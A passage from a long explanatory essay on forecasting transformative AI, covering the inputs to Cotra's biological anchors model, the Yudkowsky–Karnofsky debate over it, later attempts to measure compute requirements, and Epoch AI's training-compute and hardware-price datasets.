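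### Algorithmic efficiency

The main source for the third input was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers held performance fixed and measured how much less compute newer methods needed to reach it. They set the level at the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time.

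For each later design, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP needed to process one training image by the number of images in the collection and by the number of passes through it that the design needed to match AlexNet. They mostly used public versions of the programs with the recommended settings. Six models, including AlexNet, each held the record for least compute at some point. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, and two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. The compute required halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, at its original rate, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient in that time.

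The exact figure depends on seemingly minor choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer models' learning rate fell during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks, which was a larger problem. The compute needed to match an early translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. For Go, it fell eightfold in about a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go result, like a still faster one for Dota, covered a short period and came largely from one research group. Image recognition had the longest record of the four tasks but the slowest improvement.

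Cotra had two other sources. Hernandez and Brown reproduced a test in which the time commercial software took to solve a set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months for 21 years. The head of one of the software companies had designed the test. An older study by Katja Grace covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine it in detail and used Paul Christiano's summary, which put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

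### Why Cotra assumed slower progress

Cotra lengthened these halving times to between 24 and 42 months, for two reasons that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. First, many researchers could work directly on lowering the cost of a well-defined benchmark task such as classifying images. They could not do this for a transformative model, because none existed, so its cost would fall only if improvements made for other purposes happened to carry over. Second, a transformative model might need several abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its cost might require progress on each of them.

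Hernandez and Brown had given several reasons to adjust in the other direction. Their method starts counting only when a model first reaches a given level of performance, so it leaves out the progress that made that performance possible. They estimated that enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. They concluded that their approach probably underestimated algorithmic progress. But they doubted, as Cotra did, that the rate would carry over to every task, and thought that some kinds of reasoning might see only small gains.

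Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" over how far to adjust the figures, and expected some readers to prefer to assume faster progress. She wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

She also set a separate rate for each hypothesis and a limit on the total saving by 2100. She reasoned that if a transformative model needs only as much compute as a human lifetime, the algorithms of 2020 must already be fairly good, so there is less left to improve.

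| Hypothesis | Halving time | Largest total saving | Year in which steady progress reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2053 |

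The last column is calculated from the other two, counting from 2020. A logistic curve bends slightly before the year in that column and has achieved about half the maximum saving by then.

Studies like Hernandez and Brown's can inform the halving times but not the limits, because a trend that has not yet slowed doesn't show where it will stop. The limits are judgements about how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the best possible ones, and estimating that is much like estimating the compute requirement itself.

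### When each uncertainty dominates

How much do errors in these inputs matter, compared with errors in the requirement? Let D be the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the effective compute of 2020 and the requirement, and let g be the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year. If growth is constant, the wait is

**t = D / g**

Small errors in D and g, written ΔD and Δg, then change the wait by approximately

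**Δt / t ≈ ΔD / D − Δg / g**

The compute requirement is a larger source of error than the growth rate only if its error as a share of the distance is larger than the proportional error in the growth rate (|ΔD/D| > |Δg/g|).

Astral Codex Ten puts the compute requirement about twelve orders of magnitude away and the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year. The logarithm of 3.6 is 0.56, so the wait is 12 / 0.56, or about 21.6 years, and transformative AI becomes affordable in 2041 or 2042. Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement adds 1.8 years. If the logarithm is 10 per cent higher, which means growth of 4.1 times a year, the wait falls by two years. Lowering the requirement about twelvefold would have the same effect.

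The approximation fails for large errors, but the exact rule is that doubling g has the same effect as halving D. The table applies this rule to Cotra's hypotheses, starting from the 10²³ FLOP of the largest runs in 2020. The last column gives the growth rate that would produce the same wait if the distance were twelve orders of magnitude.

| Hypothesis | D | Wait at 3.6 times a year | Equivalent growth with D = 12 |
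|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 years | 21.6 times a year |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14 years | 6.8 times a year |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 years | 3.8 times a year |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27 years | 2.8 times a year |
| Evolution | 18 | 32 years | 2.3 times a year |

Roughly the middle half of Cotra's probability lies between the short and long horizon medians. The compute requirement was therefore the main uncertainty only for someone who could be confident in 2020 that effective compute would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 6.8 a year.

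That confidence would have been hard to justify. In what they called the more speculative part of their paper, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, or about 14 times a year. Most of that growth came from extra compute, whose growth OpenAI had measured in 2018. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data lengthened compute's doubling time from 3.6 months to about six, which lowers its growth rate by 40 per cent. Even the historical rate of algorithmic progress was uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a doubling of effective compute every nine months for image classifiers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. If the other two inputs stay as they were and algorithms improve without limit, the ends of that interval give waits of about 8 and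 22 years. Uncertainty in this one measured rate could therefore move the date as far as replacing the medium horizon hypothesis with the lifetime hypothesis.

### What changes when growth levels off

Constant growth is a simplification, because Cotra's spending and efficiency paths level off. The next table gives the approximate gains in orders of magnitude under the medium horizon hypothesis, assuming that growth stops abruptly at each limit and that American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020.

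| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Total | Growth per year | Delay per extra order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 4.35 | 7.4 times | 1.1 years |
| 2025–2040 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 6.06 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| 2040–2060 | 0.84 | 2.41 | 0 | 3.25 | 1.5 times | 6.2 years |

Effective compute grows by an average factor of 3.3 a year over the first twenty years, close to the constant rate of 3.6. Growth slows sharply after 2040, so effective compute grows by the twelve orders of magnitude by the late 2040s instead of the early 2040s. A requirement ten times higher than expected delays the date by about a year when growth is fastest, but by six years once spending and algorithms have levelled off. Cotra therefore had a stronger case for treating the requirement as the main uncertainty in the second half of the century than in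 the 2020s and 2030s, the period that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

The limits on algorithmic progress also make the forecast less sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. In the example with constant growth, a two-year halving time contributes 0.15 to g, and spending and hardware contribute 0.41. Replacing two years with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months shortens the wait from 21.6 to 19 years, provided algorithms can keep improving. But under the medium horizon hypothesis, they can reduce the compute requirement by at most three orders of magnitude. Even if researchers had achieved all of those reductions in 2020, spending and hardware would still have had to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years. A reader who entered a much faster halving time in Cotra's spreadsheet without changing the limits could have concluded that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

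Hadshar tested the trend inputs together by putting the median answers of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, into Cotra's model and leaving the requirement distribution unchanged. The answers came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, and just over thirty of them answered each question related to Cotra's inputs.

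| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of spending and hardware prices. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time for algorithms from 1.6 to 2.7 years to imitate Cotra's adjustment, the results barely changed, as one would expect if they depended heavily on the limits.

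The superforecasters' answers are not a reliable guide to the inputs. Some used outdated chip prices, the question about algorithms covered only image classification, and the superforecasters gave transformative AI far lower odds than the model did with their inputs. Hadshar also cautions that the model is very sensitive to the compute requirement, and that if the requirement is low enough, even these slow trends would allow transformative AI very soon. Still, the superforecasters' inputs shifted the model's median by forty years without any change to the biological anchors, which is as large as many of the disagreements about the anchors.

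## 2021 to 2023: attempts to narrow the requirement

The trend inputs could move the forecast by decades, but the best-known critic of Cotra's report criticized its anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), published that December, that nobody can learn from brains or evolution how much computation engineers will need.

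### Whether the anchors carry any information

The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, about when he predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two.

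Cotra had corrected one of Moravec's mistakes by counting the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the underlying error remained. He argued that evolution and engineers reach intelligence by different routes and use computation differently, so the amount that evolution used is no guide to the amount that engineers will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have a 20-watt supply, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We don't know how either turns computation into intelligence, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two amounts to match just because of that ignorance.

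Yudkowsky also thought that such estimates come out too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute and rarely forget them. He recalled that in about 2006 someone on the internet had estimated evolution's computation at around 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. By 2020, deep learning's training methods had lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected more changes of this kind, and wrote that if AI arrived in 2040, its makers would get there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

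This is in tension with the claim that the anchors are uninformative, since anyone who knows that a number is too high can use it as an upper limit. Yudkowsky gave this objection to a character called OpenPhil and admitted it had "some justice". He then separated two claims, that the anchors provide very little information about the date and that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did for reasons of his own. He named no median year, but *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

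In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from the blind trial and error that the calculation assumes, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He valued the calculation as an upper limit. If developers can afford the brute-force method by a certain year, they will probably have built transformative AI by then, using either that method or a cheaper one. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he quoted passages to show that Cotra had made the same argument in 2020. On this reading, the discovery of a cheaper method would show only that the limit was loose and would not refute the calculation.

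Karnofsky gave his own probabilities for three dates, along with the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These figures reflect judgement as well as calculation. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a 60 to 65 per cent probability of arrival by then, but he lowered it to 50 per cent because he thought people who predict something so unusual carry a burden of proof.

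He also answered the comparison with watts. Power consumption would be worth analysing, he wrote, if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption, and if they had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption. He thought computation did meet conditions like these. This defence is better than the analogy alone because it depends on observed progress, although the comparison between programs and insects is loose.

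One commenter restated Yudkowsky's point in terms of paths through a space of possible designs. Evolution took one path and human researchers are on another, and Cotra needed to show that the length of one is evidence about the length of the other. Karnofsky replied that even if the paths differ, one could still guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. That guess is easy to accept because evolution has no foresight, but a similar guess is harder to accept for the neural network hypotheses, to which Cotra gave 65 per cent of her probability. They provide an upper limit only if the method they assume works with enough compute, and in 2021 nobody knew whether it would.

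### What could have settled the dispute

Yudkowsky suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size Cotra had calculated for a brain, it would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design not too different from GPT-3's, after decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender for transformative AI. Developers could produce relevant evidence by training larger models. If performance levelled off, the neural network hypotheses would no longer provide an upper limit. Continued improvement would preserve the limit but add no support for the median of 2050.

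By 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that Cotra's assumptions had held up in most cases where her contemporaries had challenged them. The evidence is a less clear test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers changed their training methods as they scaled up rather than simply enlarging GPT-3.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments could be tested immediately. He read Cotra as assuming that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a task every two to three years. This implied that researchers using methods from before 2017 could have matched the language model GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that researchers using methods from 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He found both implausible. Hernandez and Brown's guess that an older program would have needed a thousand times as much compute to match AlphaGo supports his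 doubt about Go. But such experiments measure algorithmic efficiency, so the part of his attack that was easiest to check concerned a trend input, not the anchors.

The arrival of transformative AI would do little to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. If it came in 2030 with much less compute than Cotra expected, Yudkowsky could point out that engineers had found their own route, and Karnofsky could point out that the upper limit had held. The evidence would count against the limit only if transformative AI still had not arrived long after the brute-force method became affordable. Karnofsky's reading of the estimate as an upper limit makes Cotra's method easier to defend but less useful for Open Philanthropy's original question, which was about the next ten to twenty years.

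### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. The table sorts Cotra's reasons by whether they came from new measurements or observations, a changed target or a changed judgement. Cotra listed the reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance, and the table keeps that order.

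| Reason | Effect on the date | Kind of reason | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Earlier | Changed target | Model size and horizon length |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills quickly | Earlier | Changed judgement, following from the new target | Horizon length |
| Scaling up language models to about the size of a brain deserves its own hypothesis | Earlier | Changed judgement | Horizon length |
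| Profits and AI assistance will speed up research | Earlier | Changed judgement | Trend inputs |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | New observation | Whether the method works at all |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Earlier | New measurement | None directly |
| Computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than assumed | Earlier | Corrected measurement | FLOP per dollar |
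| Larger models need more data than assumed | Later | New measurement | Data needed for training |
| Companies made less commercial use of language models than expected | Later | New observation | None directly |

The first change was to the target. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, they would need only one after building AI developers that made the field ten times faster. The definition of transformative AI stayed the same, and nobody had learned anything new about the compute needed for the original model, but the model that had to be trained to bring about transformative AI was now smaller and easier to train.

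The new target also weakened the main argument for long horizons, which rested on the need for meta-learning. Cotra no longer considered meta-learning necessary at the start, though two years had produced little evidence that it would take less compute than she had thought. A model that writes code can learn slowly from the enormous amount of existing code, and code records most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. She also gave separate weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as training a language model of roughly brain size. Such a model has a horizon of one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 subjective seconds in her short horizon hypothesis.

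One reader objected that this overestimated the importance of researchers' labour. The recent benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and a lot of compute, so AI developers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. If so, the smaller target would be easier to reach, but reaching it would not bring transformative AI so quickly.

The measurements had less influence. Cotra multiplied three corrections to the 2020 price of computation, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, to get a factor of about nine. At the growth rates in her model, that factor accounts for about two of the ten years by which the median moved. None of her reasons for earlier dates was a new measurement of algorithmic efficiency, although she expected larger research budgets and AI assistance to make it improve faster.

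The Chinchilla scaling study, named after the language model its researchers trained, provided the new measurement of data needs. It suggested an α of 1 instead of Cotra's 0.8. She took this as a reason for later dates, because a model the size of a brain would need more data. Several readers drew the opposite conclusion, because Chinchilla had shown developers how to get better performance from the same compute. Anyone who starts from a level of performance instead of the size of the brain should therefore expect the compute requirement to fall. Both inferences are valid, and which one a forecaster makes depends on whether they trust the brain-size anchor, a question that more data on scaling could not settle.

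The trend inputs also determined the shape of the new forecast. A reader pointed out that it gave transformative AI a probability of almost 4 per cent a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1 per cent a year in the following decade. Cotra answered that spending on training was rising fast from a low level and could not keep rising at that pace into the 2040s. She called her numbers volatile and named biases in both directions: people who have published a forecast have an incentive to change it slowly, and most of her social circle already believed in early dates.

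### Measuring the effect of horizon length

Cotra shortened the likely horizon in her revision without any measurement of how horizons affect training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), from OpenAI, provided such a measurement. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, and delayed feedback matters most in this setting.

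They first needed a way to measure performance. Language models have a loss, a measure of prediction error that falls smoothly as compute grows, but game scores are irregular. In the shooting game StarPilot, a program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points and not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute. A program's intrinsic performance, I, is the smallest amount of compute with which a model of any size in the same family could reach the same score. They trained models on three simple video games, on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and on a task with handwritten digits, and found that one equation fitted all of them approximately:

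**I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b**

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to each task. If interactions are unlimited, only the model's size limits its performance, and if size is unlimited, only the number of interactions does.

With the digits, the researchers could vary the horizon without changing the task. The model sees one digit at a time, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 or 0. Since this task has no delay, the researchers created one inside the training algorithm. At a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits each reward to the guess that earned it. At a horizon of h, it spreads the credit over roughly the last h guesses, almost all of which had nothing to do with the reward. The researchers tried horizons from 1 to 256 on models from one sixty-fourth of the standard size to eight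 times that size.

Theory predicts the result. Misplaced credit adds noise to the training signal, and the variance of that noise grows roughly in proportion to h. The algorithm can average the noise away by using more guesses for each adjustment, and twice the variance takes twice as many guesses. The total therefore has a fixed part and a part that grows with the horizon:

**interactions needed ≈ A + B × h**

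Hilton and colleagues counted the guesses each model made before it got 99 per cent of digits right. The results followed this line closely, though less so for large models and short horizons. Lengthening the very shortest horizons even reduced the number of guesses, and the team attributed this to badly tuned settings.

Cotra's formula has no fixed part, because H multiplies everything else. How much this matters depends on the size of A. Suppose A is 1,000,000 and B is 1,000 (invented values). Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10,000 raises the number of interactions from about 1 million to 11 million, an elevenfold increase. Cotra's formula would give a ten-thousandfold increase. Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 to 1 million multiplies the interactions by 91, close to the hundredfold increase that Cotra's formula gives.

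Hilton and colleagues concluded that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. The compute requirement grows in proportion to the horizon length only once its fixed part is negligible, and they did not know whether any realistic task reaches that point. If most don't, Cotra's long horizon hypothesis overstates the requirement.

Their other results gave less hope of narrowing the requirement. A model needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as a model of the same size needed on digits with a horizon of 1. The best model size for a given amount of compute grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the task. These exponents correspond to α values of 1.5 and 0.25 in Cotra's formula. With those values, a model 100,000 times larger would need 30 million times or 18 times as much data, respectively. Hilton and colleagues warned against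 taking the exact exponents literally, and thought it possible that careful measurement would give about 0.5 for every task. But they also noted that Cotra's method extrapolates so far that it needs a very precise value for the exponent.

The main weakness of the digit experiment is that its horizon is a setting of the algorithm rather than a feature of the task. Each digit is independent of the last, so the model never has to discover a useful sequence of actions, as a program playing StarCraft or running a company would. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged this and called the environment a toy. They speculated that the horizon of a real task depends on the delay between the behavior a program is currently learning and its reward, and that this delay could grow during training as the program masters the skills with quick feedback. They had no way to measure that delay.

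*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) objects more broadly that earlier work in the field, including the 2023 paper, fitted curves to results without checking whether the curves predicted new ones. The study found that a variant of the Elo ratings used in chess extrapolates well as a performance measure, but it argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. If this is right, forecasters can't assume that constants measured on games apply to a scientist's work.

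The experiment gave some support to the assumption in Cotra's formula that compute grows in proportion to the horizon when horizons are long. It did not narrow the horizon's range of about eight orders of magnitude, because nobody could say which horizon a transformative task has.

### From prediction error to a compute requirement

In 2023, Epoch AI introduced the Direct Approach, a method that doesn't use comparisons to the brain or horizon lengths. It estimates how much compute a language model would need to produce output indistinguishable from a person's on a given task. *Now this is forecasting*, a forum post explaining the method, describes its central assumption that an AI that can do this is as competent as the person at that task.

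It starts from the model's loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss measures how improbable the actual next token was, on average, under the model's predictions. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The excess loss is the part above this minimum, and it measures how far the model's predictions differ from the way people write.

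An ideal judge would know how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token and, after each token of a text, would update the odds that a person wrote it. If a person did write it, each token raises the natural logarithm of the odds by the excess loss, on average. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 requires a rise of 4.6, which takes about 23 tokens if the excess loss is 0.2 and about 230 if it is 0.02. Halving the excess loss therefore doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human.

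Real people are worse at this than the ideal judge. The human slowdown factor is the number of times more text that they need. The forecaster also chooses how long a text the model has to produce without being caught, which might be the length of a scientific paper. Together these determine the largest excess loss that the model can have:

**allowed excess loss = 4.6 × slowdown factor / length of text in tokens**

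The last step uses the Chinchilla study's formula, which relates loss to model size and data, to find the compute at which the excess loss falls to the allowed level. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has an excess loss of 0.2, and the excess loss halves each time compute grows a hundredfold, which is close to what the formula gives. The requirement for a text of 10,000 tokens is then as follows.

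| Human slowdown factor | Allowed excess loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ideal judge) | 0.00046 | 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| 10 | 0.0046 | 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.046 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Epoch AI treated such a figure as an upper bound, because a model may do a job without being able to imitate every habit of the people who do it, and because developers may find ways to train it that use less compute than predicting text. To get a date, Epoch AI combined the requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency, much as Cotra had.

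The method replaces many of Cotra's guesses with measurements. Researchers have measured the loss of many models, and they could measure the slowdown factor by asking people to tell human texts from generated ones. They still have to choose how long a text a model must be able to imitate to count as transformative, such as a page, a paper or a year of someone's work. In this example, making the text ten times longer multiplies the requirement by about four million, and dividing the slowdown factor by ten has exactly the same effect. *Now this is forecasting* reports that the median date is sensitive to both the slowdown factor and the threshold for indistinguishability. The three requirements in the table range from the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis to the median of the evolution hypothesis.

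The slowdown factor also undermines the claim that the estimate is an upper bound. A model can fool real people by matching them only in the respects they notice, whereas an ideal judge would check every respect that shows in a text of that length. Real people may miss a subtle error in the middle of a proof, for example. Forecasters could insist on expert judges with plenty of time, but such judges would have a lower slowdown factor, which raises the requirement by orders of magnitude. Some work also can't be shown in a text, so a convincing report of an experiment is not evidence that its writer could have carried one out.

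Nobody has a perfect predictor to test, so researchers extrapolate the minimum loss from a fitted curve. In the middle row of the table, the allowed excess loss is 0.0046, and an error of 0.01 in the estimated minimum would be more than twice that. Epoch AI found inconsistencies in the Chinchilla formula, and correcting them moved the dates in its model earlier. Researchers could find this mistake by checking the formula against data, which is one advantage the method has over the anchors.

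The Direct Approach went further than the horizon experiments towards making the requirement measurable, by reducing a dispute about brains, genomes and evolution to a curve that researchers can keep refitting and a threshold that somebody has to choose. The choice of threshold could still change the estimate by many orders of magnitude, and measuring loss could not settle it. Later forecasters looked for a threshold in records of what models can do. For example, the AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), sets its compute requirement for automated coding by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that models complete.

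## 2021 to 2026: the trend datasets and their users

While critics argued about how much compute transformative AI would require, other researchers took up the other half of Cotra's forecast, how much compute would be available, which can be studied without understanding intelligence. In the 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, kept Cotra's division between required and available compute and focused on the latter. He found her treatment of it impressive and said he could not comment on the rest of her model.

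Heim had little data to work with. His analysis covered 57 systems, and in the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute* he noted that anyone studying compute trends first had to build a dataset. The existing estimates used different methods, depending on what each developer had published, and did not show how much of the growth came from larger budgets and how much from better chips. Heim asked developers to publish the FLOP used in the final training run, the number and type of chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved, and the rough cost. He suggested that conferences could require this and that a plug-in could record compute automatically. Karnofsky had said in an interview that August that better compute projections could change his mind a lot, though he expected them to be much like the existing ones.

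Many developers still don't publish these details, so Epoch AI estimates what they leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), its database began as the dataset for a research paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by 24 November 2026 the database covered more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950.

### Training compute

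Each record in the database describes one model. It gives the publication date, organisation, type of task, source link, number of parameters, training data size, training compute and, where possible, the hardware and cost. If the model is classed as notable, the record also gives the reason. A model is notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important or has many users. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand.

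When a developer does not report training compute, the staff prefer to count the operations, a method that Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. In a typical language model, each parameter performs about two operations on every token that the model reads, and the adjustment that follows takes about twice as many again. This gives a simple rule:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The token count includes repeats if the model reads its data more than once. The 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI added up the operations in every layer and got 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule of six, with the 213 million parameters in the original paper, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is nearly 40 per cent more, though the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

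If the size of the model or its data is unknown, the hardware can provide an estimate:

**training FLOP ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation**

OpenAI wrote that its largest ImageGPT model had trained for about 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 V100 chips running for a day. To estimate the training compute, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It also assumed a utilisation of 30 per cent. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, usually 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. These figures give an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

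For models from the most secretive developers, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It labels these estimates so that researchers can leave them out when they study how compute affects benchmark scores, since including them would be circular.

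Each record also has a label for its accuracy. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3 either side of the estimate for "confident" records, a factor of 10 for "likely" and a factor of 31 for "speculative". The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower figure is about twice the compute of GPT-3.

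To find the trend, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute, C, against the publication date, t:

**log₁₀ C = a + b × t**

Compute then grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Epoch AI estimated this factor at 4.7 for 428 notable models published since 2010, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 5.2. (The headline figure for the same trend is 4.4.) The interval is much narrower than the uncertainty in a typical record because random errors in hundreds of records mostly cancel out.

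Errors that many records share do not cancel. If developers disclosed less every year, and the estimates therefore drifted from accurate in 2020 to a third of the true values in 2026, compute would be growing sixfold a year while the trend line showed fivefold growth. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates have no such bias, and the interval doesn't allow for one.

The choice of models can also affect the estimated trend more than statistical error does. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted the trend to several groups of models, including the "largest", meaning those that ranked among the top ten by training compute when they came out.

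| Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Largest models since 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Largest models since 2018, without two AlphaGo programs | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Largest models since 2018, with the AlphaGo programs | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models since mid-2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
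| Largest language models since mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The AlphaGo programs used most of their compute to simulate games, and including them makes later growth look slower. Language models grew unusually fast until about 2020 because they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Epoch AI summarised the recent trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

It then checked whether these rates would have predicted GPT-4's training compute. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4 times a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two. This is an easy test, because the data behind the rates include GPT-4. A fairer test uses only models from before GPT-3, which gave growth rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year. Those rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range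 of less than one order of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of current figures last updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The same overview, from September 2026, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI had released Grok 4 fourteen months earlier. At 5 times a year, the record should have risen about sevenfold in that time. Either growth had slowed or developers had trained larger models without revealing enough for an estimate, and the database can't be used to tell which.

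Some of the past growth in training compute also came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, but would have grown by a factor of only 3.2 a year (interval 2.3 to 4.3) if every run had lasted exactly one year. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs, because a model that takes years to train would be out of date when it was finished.

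### Hardware prices

To separate the effect of better chips from that of larger budgets, researchers need a record of chip prices. One widely available version, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), divides each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its inflation-adjusted purchase price. It leaves out electricity and cooling, and it uses 32-bit speed even though AI training now mostly uses less precise, faster arithmetic.

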